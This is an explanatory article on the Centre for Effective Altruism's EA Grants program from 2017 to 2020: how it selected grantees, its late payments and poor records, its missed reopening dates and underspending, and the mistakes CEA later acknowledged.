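# Delays and management problems in the Centre for Effective Altruism's EA Grants program

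## What EA Grants was and how it ran from 2017 to 2020

Effective Altruism Grants (EA Grants) was a program through which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gave small grants to individuals and start-up projects between 2017 and 2020. CEA is a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, a loose community of people who try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. When the program began, CEA also organized the EA Global conferences, managed an online forum and advised local groups. Its small staff grew from 17 to 21 people in 2017, according to *CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans* (2017).

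The program was meant to fill a gap between large and small donors. Large foundations such as the Open Philanthropy Project rarely noticed a single researcher who needed a few months' living costs, and small donors seldom had the time or knowledge to vet one. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also had more ideas than staff to carry them out. It explained in *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that it could not do everything in-house and hoped to spur other people to start new projects.

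EA Grants followed EA Ventures, which had tried to match projects with willing donors. Unlike its predecessor, the new program already had its funding and focused more on individuals than on start-ups, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, May 2017* (2017). Will MacAskill, who moved from chief executive to president of CEA that year, announced it at the EA Global conference in Boston.

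### The first open round, summer 2017

Max Dalton set out the terms in *Announcing Effective Altruism Grants* on 9 June 2017. Individuals could ask for up to £100,000 (about $130,000 at the time), and CEA would spend no more than £500,000 that year. His examples of suitable projects included a book proposal on factory farming, an unpaid think-tank internship and several months off work to volunteer and plan a career. CEA would pay in quarterly instalments, each conditional on an itemized report of the last quarter's spending. It would not end a grant just because early results were disappointing, since the program followed "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few large successes.

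Applicants had about three weeks to apply, until 1 July. CEA planned interviews for the week of 24 July, decisions by 1 August and the first payments no earlier than 15 August. It set this tight timetable because it expected study to be one of the main uses of the money and wanted to decide before the academic year started. But it turned out that CEA could not pay for degrees under its charitable objects (the purposes on which a charity may legally spend), and the Open Philanthropy Project agreed to consider some of the students instead.

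According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's review that September, the round received 722 applications. In the first stage, three staff members called "grants associates" rejected the 413 applications (57 percent) that clearly failed the criteria, leaving 309.

In the second stage, staff scored each remaining applicant on track record, values and plans. They weighted each score by how well they thought it predicted a project's success, combined the three into a single score and ranked the applicants. They then went down the ranking, debated the applicants they had scored differently, and chose 63 to interview. They based that number on the budget and the available staff time, which was most of three people's time for two weeks.

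Most of the 63 applicants had three ten-minute interviews. People the staff already knew well had only one, and those with skills that nobody at CEA could judge also spoke with an outside expert. The interviewers adjusted the written scores, with each interviewer's view counting most in the category they had focused on. The team then went down the new ranking and assigned sums until the money ran out. It then adjusted individual amounts based on how much it trusted the score, what the applicant would do without a grant, what could go wrong, and how much good a little more money would do.

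CEA kept the application forms short because it reasoned that the multi-page proposals foundations usually ask for would take more work than grants of this size could justify. It accepted that this would disadvantage projects that are hard to explain briefly. Staff scored the written applications without names because many of the strongest applicants were already deeply involved in the movement, and the assessors tended to know them. One assessor had applied for a grant, so CEA kept him out of every discussion of his application and hid his score and ranking from him. When staff had conflicts of interest with other finalists, CEA found replacement interviewers and had the staff member concerned step out of the decision.

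CEA selected 22 candidates to fund in part or in full, about 3 percent of applicants and a third of those it interviewed. It passed another 11 on to the Open Philanthropy Project. It allocated £369,924, an average of roughly £16,800 per grant, and kept the rest of the £500,000 to extend some of these grants if the work went well. A reader who commented on the review calculated that 65 percent of the money went to building the effective altruism community, 33 percent to work on the long-term future, and about 1 percent each to animal welfare and to global health and development.

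CEA's later figures for this round differ from these. Its year-end review in December 2017 listed 21 projects and £370,000. One of the 22 people selected may have dropped out, or two may have shared a project, but CEA did not explain the difference. By September 2018, CEA was saying the round had distributed "around £500,000". The grantees may have later received the roughly £130,000 held in reserve, or the post may have simply used the budget figure. The safer figure is £369,924, because it is the amount CEA had allocated when it wrote the detailed account.

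### What the round cost in staff time

By the time of the review, CEA had spent about 740 staff hours on the round and expected to spend another 100, mostly on finding mentors for grantees and checking compliance with financial rules. A year later it rounded the total to about 800. The 740 hours averaged about one hour for each of the 722 applications, or 34 hours for each of the 22 grants. Including the extra 100 hours brings the average to about 38 hours per grant.

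The 740 hours CEA spent came to an hour per application, which was a lot of work for a charity of about 20 people. It equals six weeks of full-time work for three people. The original timetable left one month between the closing date and the final decisions, in which three full-time people can work about 530 hours. Not all of the 740 hours fell within that month, since CEA said that much of the time went into building its internal systems and its relationships with other funders, but the timetable still left very little slack.

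The interviews were a small part of the workload. At half an hour each, 63 interviews take a little over 30 hours. Reading applications is the main strain on a team in an open round, and the team does not control how many arrive. Spending ten more minutes on each of 722 applications adds 120 hours, a full working week for all three assessors, and about 97 percent of those applications will not lead to a grant. A foundation that invites its applicants can decide how many to consider. CEA put its application form online, and later admitted that it had underestimated how many applications it would receive.

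CEA calculated that it distributed £600 per staff hour, compared with an estimated £20,000 for the Open Philanthropy Project. The £600 figure is based on distributing the full £500,000 over 840 hours; using the amount actually allocated, it is closer to £440. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker objected in the comments that evaluating this many applicants would take that foundation substantially more than the 25 hours CEA had assumed. The review's author replied that the 25 hours were for a single grant of about £500,000, not for many small grants adding up to that amount. The thirtyfold gap is therefore largely due to dividing the money among many people, as the program was designed to do.

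The author argued that the grants justified the staff time, based on two estimates. CEA valued an average staff hour at about £56, which made the time worth about £47,000, or an eighth of the money allocated, though a colleague thought the hourly value should be at least double. CEA also guessed that about a quarter of the funded projects would not have happened without the grants, and that the owners of the rest would have spent less time on them. It expected a second round to take far fewer staff hours because the systems were already in place.

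### The referral round, 2018

Kerry Vaughan, the head of a new team for "individual outreach", took over the next round from the people who had built those systems. Members of CEA's research team, which Dalton led, had set up the program in 2017. Roxanne, as commenters address the review's author, told readers that she would stop working on it after 6 October. The new team's other work included one-to-one mentoring, meetings at conferences and retreats for committed members of the movement.

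In December 2017 CEA announced that it would accept applications for EA Grants throughout 2018, with a much larger budget. It also planned to give even more weight to the applicant and less to the plan. It argued that most plans were speculative and likely to change, and that its staff had little time to monitor projects after funding them. It also argued that staff could get better at judging people but could not become experts in every subject applicants proposed.

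The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) did not open the public round it had intended for early 2018. CEA realized that it lacked the staff to process the applications it expected, and chose to spend the time it had on its retreats and on launching a separate program, Community Building Grants (*EA Grants applications are now open*, 2018). Those grants mainly paid people to organize local effective altruism groups, full-time or part-time (*Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants*).

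As a stopgap, CEA sent links to the EA Grants application form to some members of the movement whose judgment it trusted. Only people who received the link could apply. This referral round produced 22 grants worth about $850,000, an average of about $39,000, compared with roughly $22,000 in 2017 at the exchange rate in Dalton's announcement. The grantees included a productivity coach, a political scientist moving into AI policy, a researcher on the psychology of altruism, and Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps found new charities.

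CEA said that the referral round took substantially less staff time than the first round, but did not say how many hours either took. It acknowledged that relying on referrals made it less likely to hear from people outside its networks, and that some people may never have developed a good proposal because they did not know the money was available. Outsiders also could not easily check who had received grants. When a reader on the EA Forum asked for a full list of the round's grantees and grant amounts, the reply was that no full list existed yet and that CEA would probably share details of some grants but not all.

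### The second open round, autumn 2018

CEA reopened the program to the public on 17 September 2018, with applications due by 14 October. The new procedure had five stages: a short application, a long application, a reference check, an interview and a final decision. CEA split the form in two because in 2017 it had been able to reject many applications after a brief look, and because it suspected that the original form had deterred some plausible candidates. Applicants who reached the long form had to name three references, each of whom would fill in a short survey about them.

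The 2018 announcement also capped the number of applicants who could go on to the long application at 100. In the 2017 round, 309 applicants had passed the first stage, about three times that number. CEA accepted that the cap would exclude some people it might otherwise have funded, and it planned to tell applicants who had probably missed out only because of the cap to apply again later.

Assessors considered three questions about the applicants who got through. The first was how valuable the project would be if it went well, counting both its direct results and what the applicant and the wider movement would learn from it. The second was whether the applicant suited the project. The third was what would happen without the grant, which in principle favored little-known applicants and unusual causes because they had the fewest other sources of funding. CEA generally expected to commit less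 than $130,000 to any one project.

CEA planned to make final decisions in early December. No published total for this round has been found, nor any count of applications or grants. A commenter on CEA's November 2019 update had not seen an amount announced either, and asked for one.

### Nicole Ross, 2019 and the closure

Nicole Ross (2019), whom CEA hired as its first full-time grants evaluator, wrote that various staff members had managed EA Grants part-time alongside other roles from June 2017 to December 2018. At the busiest point of the 2017 round, three of them worked on it more or less full-time. Ross had previously worked on research and grant operations at the Open Philanthropy Project and GiveWell. She joined CEA in December 2018, the month in which it had planned to make the autumn round's decisions.

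By November 2019 she had approved only 11 grants, worth about $150,000 in total. Some were urgent requests, and others were applications that had been pending for a long time. She wrote that she would not have felt confident about two of them without a trip to movement events in Prague and Stockholm, where she met people outside the program's usual British and American circles. She spent most of her year sorting out the late payments and poor records she had inherited. CEA never held the public round it had tentatively planned for early 2019.

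The published figures add up to roughly $1.5 million: about $480,000 from the first round, $850,000 from the referral round and Ross's $150,000. Grants from the autumn 2018 round would add to that total, though some may already be counted among the long-pending applications Ross approved.

In the same update, Ross thought it fairly likely that the program would not continue in its existing form, mainly because its applicants overlapped with those of another funder. In April 2020, she announced in *Nicole_Ross's Quick takes* that EA Grants was no longer considering new grants, and she directed people who needed money to EA Funds.

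CEA had launched the EA Funds platform in March 2017. Donors pay into one of several pooled funds, each devoted to a broad cause, and that fund's managers decide where the money goes. In its first year the platform took in about $2.6 million from almost 2,500 donors, part of which went directly to charities the donors had chosen. When EA Grants closed, three of its funds were accepting applications, for work on animal welfare, the long-term future and the effective altruism movement. The fourth, for global health and development, did not take open applications, so people with small projects in that field could not apply there instead. Community Building Grants stayed open, as a commenter pointed out under the closure notice.

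## What CEA admitted and how it explained the failures

CEA twice wrote at length about its failures with EA Grants. The team behind the first round listed its mistakes in autumn 2017, soon after choosing the grantees, and Nicole Ross described much more serious ones in November 2019. *Mistakes we've made*, CEA's public page of acknowledged errors, covers both sets of mistakes more briefly.

### The mistakes CEA listed in 2017

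The Centre for Effective Altruism called its own communication in the first round confusing. It hardly advertised the program at first, then announced it in the movement's newsletter only shortly before the deadline, which it extended by two days. Applications were open for about three weeks in total, so people who first heard of the grants from the newsletter had little time to prepare.

CEA also received far more applications than it had expected. Staff had less time for each one in the first sift than they wanted, and replies were late. CEA admitted that it had not properly told applicants about these delays. It concluded that it should have set less ambitious dates for its replies and told every applicant in writing as soon as the timetable changed. It did not say how far it had overrun its 1 August date for decisions.

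The last mistake on the list was that CEA had encouraged people to apply for tuition without making it clear enough that it might be unable to pay. As a result, some people applied for money that CEA's charitable objects did not allow it to give. The Open Philanthropy Project would consider only those doing research in its own priority areas.

CEA listed one other problem under "difficulties" rather than mistakes. Many applicants proposed studies or charities that its staff felt unqualified to assess. CEA rejected most of these proposals and referred a few to specialists at the Open Philanthropy Project.

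All of this concerns how CEA handled applicants. The 2017 team did not mention late payments, perhaps because it was too early to see them. The first payments could have gone out no more than about seven weeks before the team published its review. The 100 further staff hours it had planned for the round seem too few in hindsight. Under the quarterly instalments that Dalton had announced, 22 grants of up to a year could mean as many as 88 payments, and CEA would have to check a spending report before each one after the first. Even if arranging mentors for the grantees took no time, 100 hours would allow little more than an hour per payment.

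### Unrecorded promises and late payments

Ross (2019), in *Update on CEA's EA Grants Program*, gave the fuller account on 8 November. After interviewing former employees, grantees and others involved, and reading the documents from the program's first 18 months, she listed five problems. Poor records and late payments caused most of the harm she described. The other three were that CEA had not explained how EA Grants differed from other funders, had not consistently checked what grants had achieved, and had not been open enough about these problems.

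CEA had no well-organized list of who had applied, which applications it was still considering and which it had approved or rejected. Staff sometimes promised people grants verbally without fully documenting the promise. Such promises are easy to lose track of when the person who made them moves to other work, and EA Grants changed hands twice in its first 18 months. As a result, Ross wrote, CEA struggled to track what it had committed to pay and who was still waiting for an answer.

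CEA also lacked proper procedures for sending the money, so a grant could be late even when staff had recorded it. When recording and payment both went wrong, the grantee could wait a very long time.

Because of the same gaps, Ross had to track down documents for CEA's independent British audit in August 2019, and CEA spent much longer preparing for it than it should have. The missing paperwork may also have made it harder to judge the grants. Ross found some of them exciting and some worrying, but for others she did not have enough information to judge their impact.

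In the first version of her post, Ross put the payment delays at "up to six months". CEA later learned of a grantee who had waited about a year, and she corrected the post, apologized again and added that other people could plausibly have waited as long. She had by then spent most of a year rebuilding the records and had still missed this case. One year is therefore the longest delay CEA knew about, and there may have been longer ones. The figure covers only the time between the promise of a grant and the payment, not any earlier wait for a decision.

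Ross wrote that CEA knew of cases where late payment had contributed to "difficult financial or career situations". She did not say how many people this affected or what happened to them, and some may not have wanted her to. According to the 2017 review, most grantees in that round had asked for a living wage at or below what a nonprofit would normally pay. CEA thought that without the grants, many would have looked for other funders, taken paid work or gone into personal debt. A grantee whose money was late would face much the same choices, possibly after giving up a job or turning down other work because CEA had approved the grant.

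Ross wrote that "EA Grants caused significant harm through delays and poor communication" and told the people whom the program had hurt or disappointed that she was deeply sorry. She was apologizing on CEA's behalf for a program that other people had run for most of its life. She also said CEA had been mistaken in not acting sooner to improve the program and in not being more open while it did so.

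On its mistakes page, the Centre for Effective Altruism admits to the poor records, verbal promises and slow payments, and repeats that they contributed to financial and career difficulties. It says some grantees waited "an inordinately long time" for their money, but gives no figure. Ross says in his post, which the page links to, that the wait could be a year.

### Late decisions from the autumn 2018 round

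Some applicants also waited months for an answer. When the Centre for Effective Altruism reopened the program in September 2018, it told applicants to expect final decisions in early December and promised to keep them informed by email. It capped the second stage so that staff could assess everyone on time.

According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, October/November 2018* (2018), staff were still reviewing the detailed proposals on 1 November and would start interviews that month. That left them only about five weeks for interviews, reference checks and decisions. Ross, who was going to run the program, would not arrive until December and, like the other new hires, was joining on a three-month trial.

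Some decisions were still outstanding well into 2019. Ross told a Forum user called Khorton that most decisions and payments were complete, but that a few of each were "very delayed". Her promise in the same comment to publish more "later in the year" dates it to 2019, before her November update. She seems to have been answering a question about the autumn round, the most recent one at the time. She said she was in touch with the people still waiting, and attributed the delay to staff changes, an internal audit of CEA's legal processes, and complications with a few applications.

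The first two reasons fit CEA's other publications. The program was passing to a new manager in the month the decisions were due, and CEA had just replaced its operations specialist in Britain. As for the legal audit, CEA reported in June 2019 that it was improving its due diligence (the checks a charity makes before it pays someone) for EA Grants and clarifying which organizations it could legally support through EA Funds. Little is known about the complicated applications, though CEA said that a few "especially complex cases" had also delayed decisions on its Community Building Grants that spring.

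The number of applications had been the main cause of delay in 2017, so CEA capped applications in the autumn round. Ross did not blame application numbers for the delays in that round. The cap could not prevent delays from a change of manager or a legal review.

It is unclear how long the last applicants waited. In its June 2019 update, CEA wrote that Ross had been wrapping up issues with decisions inherited from earlier rounds. The long-pending applications she approved in 2019 may have been among those cases, but she did not say which round they came from.

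### The causes CEA gave

Ross attributed the program's problems mainly to part-time management before her arrival, which had left it without the attention it needed, and to CEA's failure to foresee what systems and staff grantmaking would require. The mistakes page gives a similar but narrower explanation: payments were late because CEA had no proper system for administering grants and too few operations staff.

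This account is convincing. By September 2018, CEA had announced only 44 grants, 22 in each of its first two rounds. One person could have tracked the dates each grant was promised and paid in a spreadsheet. Most of all, CEA seems to have lacked someone with the time and clear responsibility to do this. It knew about the shortage by then. It had advertised for a full-time grants evaluator that summer, and its *CEA update, September 2018* (2018) mentions applicants for that job and for others providing "essential operations capacity".

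The 2017 team reported spending much of its time building internal systems, but two years later Ross wrote that the full infrastructure had not been in place. These statements could both be true if the team had mainly built a system for choosing grantees. It described its scoring, ranking and interviews in detail, but wrote almost nothing about how CEA would record the grants it promised or pay them out.

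CEA has also acknowledged broader problems with how it was run. It lists these separately on the mistakes page as "underlying problems" that it believes contributed to many of its mistakes. It does not say that they caused any particular grant to be late.

One reason CEA gave was that it ran too many projects. At the beginning of 2019 it had 20 staff, and it names ten projects that took up significant staff time, including three kinds of conference or forum for the movement, an online forum, Giving What We Can (which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity) and three grant programs. That is an average of two people per project, or fewer if some staff only kept the accounts or managed the office. CEA thinks that this sometimes led to poor execution and a lack of follow-through. It also thinks that by holding on to so many projects it may have kept other people from doing them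 better, and gives the example of good projects that it was "slow to fund". That could refer to EA Grants or to EA Funds, where CEA admits that payouts were slow in 2017 and 2018.

The other was leadership turnover. CEA had five executive directors or chief executives between 2016 and 2019, and it often changed its mind about which projects to take on. It now thinks its board should have given the incoming leaders more oversight and guidance. Some of this turnover overlapped with EA Grants. MacAskill stepped down as chief executive in the year the program began, and Dalton became interim executive director in January 2019, a few weeks after the autumn decisions were due. Ross did not mention the leadership changes in her November update, though the "staff changes" in her earlier comment may have included them.

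The first explanation has better evidence than the second. CEA's other grant programs had similar trouble in the same years. EA Funds payouts were slow, and CEA paid some Community Building Grants later than it had promised in spring 2019. Three programs at one small charity all struggled to pay on time, so they were probably short of the same thing, though EA Funds was also slow because each fund initially had only one manager.

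Leadership changes might help explain why EA Grants went 18 months without a full-time manager, but they are a much weaker explanation for why staff promised people money without recording the promises.

Ross cited CEA's overly broad focus as a reason for closing EA Grants, but she did not use it to explain the late payments. When a commenter argued in November 2019 that the movement was better off with several independent grantmakers, she largely agreed, but replied that CEA needed to narrow its focus and had limited staff.

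### What CEA disclosed at the time

CEA admitted the first round's delays to applicants within months, but took much longer to acknowledge the late payments. In September 2018 it explained that it had lacked the staff to run a public round earlier that year, but did not mention any problems with existing grants. In its 1 November update, it named EA Grants as one of the key projects it had advanced in the previous quarter.

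The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, June 2019* (2019) was much franker about other programs than about EA Grants. CEA admitted that it had paid some Community Building Grants late and listed three changes it would make. It also apologized for opening applications to a conference about ten days later than planned. On EA Grants, it wrote only that Ross was improving the systems, which it hoped would fix "a number of issues that occurred with past grant rounds", and did not mention that some grantees had waited months for their money.

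Ross was more candid in her reply to Khorton. She mentioned the delayed payments and said she had found other problems with how CEA had tracked and funded grants in 2017 and 2018. But her reply was a Forum comment, which far fewer people were likely to see than an official update.

CEA did not need the whole history to tell people in June that some payments were late, and an applicant deciding whether to leave a job for a grant could have used that information. There was a case for waiting, since Ross was still working out what had happened, and even the account she published in November understated the longest delay by half.

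The full list of problems appeared on the EA Forum more than two years after the first payments could have gone out. The next day, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2019) posted a notice on its website with an excerpt from the opening of the Forum post. The excerpt mentioned "operational and strategic challenges" but ended before the apology and the description of the late payments.

Ross counted this lack of openness among the program's failures. She wrote that CEA had given public updates on EA Grants about once a year and should probably have done so more often. Readers gave her credit for the post, including an anonymous commenter who disputed part of her account but called the post "a welcome improvement in transparency".

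## The criticism that CEA promised far more than it delivered

The anonymous commenter who welcomed Ross's openness in November 2019 also thought she had left out something important. The commenter wrote that throughout 2018 CEA kept announcing that a large, open round of EA Grants was about to start, and that it gave out far less money than people had reason to expect. An anonymous author made the same criticism in more detail in a long outside review of CEA, published on the EA Forum in September 2022.

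The 2022 reviewer and the 2019 commenter are very probably the same person. The reviewer claims to have been the first to raise the shortfall publicly with CEA, and the commenter was the first to do so. Their agreement therefore adds little support to the criticism, which depends on the posts they cite.

While late payments hurt people CEA had already chosen for grants, its announcements reached everyone who was thinking of applying, donating or setting up a fund. Most of them had no way to find out that the plans had changed. CEA had only part-time staff on the program, so critics also thought it was making promises it had no means of keeping.

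The pace of the first round supports the critics. CEA gave away about £440 per staff hour in that round. At that rate, giving away the £2 million it planned for 2018 would have taken some 4,500 hours, or two to three people working full-time for a year. CEA expected later rounds to go faster, but even at three times the pace, the work would have filled most of one person's year.

### The promises and the results

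| When | What CEA said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | EA Grants would run throughout 2018 with about £2 million ($2.6 million) and take applications all year | CEA took public applications for four weeks and probably spent no more than $1 million |
| 11 February 2018 | Public applications would reopen by the end of the month | They stayed closed |
| April 2018 | They would reopen by the end of June | They stayed closed |
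| 1 August 2018 | They would reopen by the end of October | They reopened on 17 September |
| Mid-August 2018 | The relaunch would have £2 million and rolling applications | Applications closed after four weeks, and at most 100 people could go on to the long form |
| 17 September 2018 | The next round would probably come early in 2019 | CEA never held it |
| End of 2018 | EA Grants and Community Building Grants would share $3.7 million | The two programs gave out less than $1.1 million in 2019 |

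The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) set out its plan for 2018 in its year-end review of 18 December 2017, promising quick answers to urgent applications and quarterly decisions on the rest. CEA (2017) also posted the review on the EA Forum, where the person who had chosen the £2 million figure explained it in a comment. The commenter said that CEA wanted to fund more projects than it had been able to afford in 2017, but had already found many of the easiest ones. They were not taking the number "too seriously" and would raise more money if enough good projects turned up. People who didn't read the comments would not have known how loose a guess the figure was.

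CEA later acknowledged the February date, which it had given in a Forum comment. The June date and the mid-August budget come from the 2022 reviewer's account of CEA's posts. In April, CEA (2018) reported that it had received more than 30 applications for Community Building Grants and expected to interview applicants and make decisions until about the start of June. So staff were busy with another program for much of the time they had to prepare for a June reopening.

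The next update, from CEA (2018), came out on 1 July, the day after the June date, and did not mention that the date had been missed. CEA wrote that one of its priorities for the new quarter was to be able to give EA Grants to "a lot more people". A lack of money does not seem to have been the obstacle, since CEA announced in the same update a £2 million grant from the Open Philanthropy Project to support all its work, particularly its two grant programs.

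A month later, CEA (2018) was more forthcoming. In a footnote, it admitted that nobody was working on EA Grants full-time, invited readers to suggest promising candidates, and promised to reopen public applications by the end of October. It reopened them six weeks early, but the critics do not give it credit for this.

But the program CEA opened in September was much smaller than the one it had described in August. After committing about $850,000 to the referral round, CEA had about $1.75 million of the planned budget left. To spend that at the referral round's average of $39,000 per grant, it would have had to fund about 45 of the 100 people who reached the long application. In 2017, it had funded 22 of the 309 people who passed its first sift.

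The Centre for Effective Altruism's promise of another round in early 2019 was less firm than its earlier ones, because it said it wanted to learn from the autumn round before committing to a date. It did not correct the statement when it became clear that the round would not happen. That November, Ross expressed regret for the confusion.

CEA's main defense, given in September 2018, was that it had been short of staff and had put other projects first. That explains why the program stayed closed, but not why CEA gave the June date, since by its own account it had realized soon after the February comment that it had underestimated the work. The 2022 reviewer found it "rather baffling" that CEA kept giving optimistic dates.

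CEA most likely overpromised because it kept assuming it would soon have more staff. Two weeks after the deadline for evaluator applications, it promised to reopen EA Grants by the end of October, but Ross did not start until December. Nothing in these posts suggests that CEA knew it would miss its dates when it gave them.

### How far the spending fell short

For 2018, the reviewer subtracts the $850,000 referral round from the planned $2.6 million to get a shortfall of $1.75 million. The two EA Funds for the long-term future and the effective altruism movement together gave out that much that year. The true shortfall may be slightly smaller, because the calculation doesn't include anything CEA paid to autumn applicants before the end of December.

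The 2019 commenter asked again, under a different Forum post, how much the two grant programs had given out. CEA replied in January 2020 that it had spent $688,875 on Community Building Grants in 2018. It could not give an exact figure for EA Grants, through which it had planned to give away £2 million, because it had no separate line for the program in its accounts and no consolidated records. It offered a quick estimate that spending was unlikely to have exceeded $1 million. CEA acknowledged that this was well below what it had announced, and blamed its optimism about how fast it could launch new programs.

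The $3.7 million budget is harder to judge. It comes from CEA's appeal for donations for 2019, as the commenter quotes it, and was separate from the $5 million that CEA needed for its own staff and activities. The reviewer reads it as a budget for 2019, but CEA's reply in January 2020 compared it with spending in 2018. The appeal's title, *CEA is fundraising for 2019*, supports the reviewer's reading, though the two programs spent less than half of $3.7 million in either year. In 2018 they spent at most about $1.7 million. In 2019 Community Building Grants spent about $875,000, and EA Grants spent less than $200,000 in that year and early 2020 combined.

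CEA never said how it meant to divide the money between EA Grants and Community Building Grants, so EA Grants' share of the shortfall is unknown. If CEA had planned to spend exactly $875,000 on Community Building Grants, EA Grants would have had a budget of about $2.8 million and underspent it by roughly $2.6 million. But CEA has since said that it also spent substantially less than expected on Community Building Grants in this period, so some of the $2.6 million came from that program.

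If EA Grants spent at most $1 million in 2018 and $200,000 afterwards, and $850,000 of that went to the referral round, no more than about $350,000 was left for the autumn 2018 applicants and everyone Ross funded later. The reviewer estimates that the autumn round paid out less than $200,000.

CEA's underspending would be defensible if it had looked for good projects and found too few, but it accepted no public applications for most of 2018, held no public round in 2019, and never blamed the underspending on weak applicants. EA Grants did have a bigger year in 2018 than in 2017, when it allocated about $480,000.

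### Who planned around the money

The best-documented case involves Nick Beckstead, who managed the EA Funds for the long-term future and for the effective altruism movement. In spring 2018 he encouraged people with small projects to try EA Grants, which he said would "have more time to vet such projects". EA Grants was then taking referrals only and would not open to the public for another five months. Beckstead was unusually well placed to know this, because he was a trustee of CEA and had investigated the £2 million grant for the Open Philanthropy Project.

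The reviewer's conclusion that even Beckstead was unaware of what was going on may have been true in the spring, but it was not by the summer. On 22 July Evan (2018), a Forum user, complained that Beckstead's two funds were making hardly any grants. Beckstead replied that EA Grants was not yet open for public applications but he hoped it soon would be.

The same exchange contains better evidence of harm than the reviewer draws from it. Beckstead said he had come to favor established organizations partly because EA Grants had started. By Evan's count, Beckstead's two funds had held more than $1 million and almost $600,000 that April. Beckstead had just recommended grants that would use up all the money in them. So a large sum from individual donors went to established organizations partly because he expected EA Grants to fund the small ones. His other reasons were that he had met fewer new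 organizations he wanted to fund than he had expected, and that he could make most of the grants he liked through the Open Philanthropy Project, which had more money.

Potential applicants were also confused. Evan told Beckstead that information about EA Grants was scarce and that others had been asking him about it. According to the reviewer, CEA never updated the program's website after the first round, so visitors in September 2018 read that applications were closed when they had just opened. The reviewer added that the site still invited educational projects that CEA could not legally fund, even after someone had pointed out the error. The program's closing page, CEA's *Effective Altruism Grants*, lists no past posts between September 2017 and September 2018. CEA had given its reopening dates in comments and newsletters, where people could easily see one promise and miss the next.

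The evidence is weaker for donors and would-be funders. The reviewer points to Facebook and LessWrong discussions in which people mentioned a multimillion-dollar round of EA Grants, and to new funding projects that seemed to be based on the assumption that the program was running normally. This is good evidence that people believed the announcements, but it is only an inference that they would otherwise have given more or set up a fund of their own.

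The reviewer also mentions accounts of donors who took the lack of an EA Grants award as a sign that a project was not worth funding. If donors did this in early or mid-2018, they were penalizing people who had never had a chance to apply, which would be a serious harm. But the reviewer does not say how many donors reasoned this way or name any project that lost funding as a result. Another Forum user was "afraid" that movement-building groups could not find other backers because funders assumed CEA had already covered the good opportunities. The 2019 commenter had a "strong intuition" that CEA's announcements had contributed to a shortage of money for new projects.

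### What Ross accepted and what she disputed

One of the five problems in Ross's update was a "lack of clarification" about how EA Grants fitted in among other funders. The commenter objected that this wording made a broken promise sound like a vague one. Ross's predecessors had clearly presented EA Grants as a major source of money for small projects, and it had then failed to become one.

Ross replied that she had meant the narrower problem that applicants could not tell which kinds of project EA Grants was likely to accept, or whether they should apply to it or to EA Funds. But she conceded almost all of the commenter's point. She wrote that CEA had stated its plans and then not revised them as the program fell behind, and that its announcements had probably misled people about how much money was available. She also agreed with the commenter that EA Grants had a history of "overpromising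 and underdelivering".

Ross was less sure that money was what new projects lacked most. Judging by what people had wanted to do in 2019, she thought support and feedback were probably scarcer, because they take a lot of a grantmaker's time. She had not heard the managers of the EA fund for movement-building say they were short of money. When the commenter asked whether feedback had also been the bigger problem in earlier years, she said she was very uncertain, since she had not been much involved in funding individuals before she took the job.

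Her evidence was also weak because EA Grants held no public round in 2019, so CEA could learn little about how many people wanted grants. The commenter had no count of unfunded projects either, so neither of them could show how large the shortage was. CEA could have found out only by running the open program it had announced.

They also disagreed about what would happen if EA Grants closed. Ross calculated that EA Funds had grown by $1.3 million in a year, and that growth at this rate would more than make up for the loss of EA Grants, which had never given away $1 million in a year. The commenter expected the need for money to grow too, and pointed out that EA Funds would give a larger share to established organizations. Ross accepted that good projects could still go unfunded if their number kept rising. She did not know what would happen to the money behind EA Grants. Since her arrival,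 almost all of it had come from one donor, who was anonymous even to her.

### How CEA revised its mistakes page

The reviewer's last charge was that CEA had played the problem down even when admitting it. CEA's original entry on the missed dates mentioned only the February 2018 comment. It said that CEA had soon realized how much work an open round would take, "did not issue a public update to our timeline", and had opened applications in September. A reader would have concluded that CEA missed one date and then gave no updates. The reviewer counted at least four later public updates, most of them too optimistic about the date, the money or both. One of these may be the August promise, which CEA kept, but the June date alone shows that the entry was wrong.

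CEA corrected it after the reviewer pointed this out. CEA now says that "several times during 2018" it announced a date for a round and then did not open one. It adds that this gave the community a "mistaken impression" of whether other sources of funding were needed. This concedes the critics' main claim about harm to people outside the program, although CEA gives no examples.

The entry for EA Grants covers CEA's missed dates but still has nothing about the money, even though CEA gave out less than half of what it had planned for 2018. The omission is odd because CEA admits on the same page that it gave out substantially less through Community Building Grants than it had publicly said it would.

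Max Dalton, by then CEA's executive director, replied to the review when it appeared. He said that CEA had checked a draft for factual errors and had added many of the reviewer's points to the page, including some old mistakes that its current staff had not known about. CEA had deliberately left out others, he said, because the page was not meant to cover every way a project had been "suboptimal". He did not say whether the EA Grants shortfall was one of them. CEA also added a link at the bottom of the page to the review, which it calls "a thorough criticism of our work".

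## The lessons CEA drew and whether they were the right ones

CEA began to repair EA Grants well before it told the public how badly the program had gone. It created Ross's full-time job and hired a contractor to process payments. By November 2019, Ross wrote, she had built consolidated records of the grants, worked with CEA's operations team to pay grantees sooner, and set up a way to monitor grants and assess them once they ended. That year CEA also kept an internal list of the commitments it had made to outsiders.

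CEA says that by default it no longer shares timelines or budgets until it is reasonably confident of meeting them. It also cut the number of projects it ran. It closed EA Grants in April 2020, and by that December EA Funds and Giving What We Can had their own leaders, who reported to the board rather than to CEA's executive director.

### How far outsiders can check the remedies

Anyone can confirm that CEA hired Ross, closed the program and let go of the other two projects, but the only evidence for the better records, the internal list and the faster payments is CEA's own account.

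CEA says that by mid-2019 it paid most grants within a month of receiving the recipient's bank details, but it has published no figures. This measure also excludes any delay before CEA received those details. The year-long delay Ross admitted to began when CEA promised the grant, so if staff forgot a verbal promise and never asked for bank details, the new measure would not count the lost time. The new system was also fairly easy to run in its first year because Ross approved only 11 grants, though CEA had older ones to pay as well.

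The claim about records is hard to reconcile with CEA's admission in January 2020 that it had no consolidated records for calculating the program's total spending. Perhaps Ross had rebuilt the list of applicants and what CEA had promised them, but nobody had matched it to the accounts.

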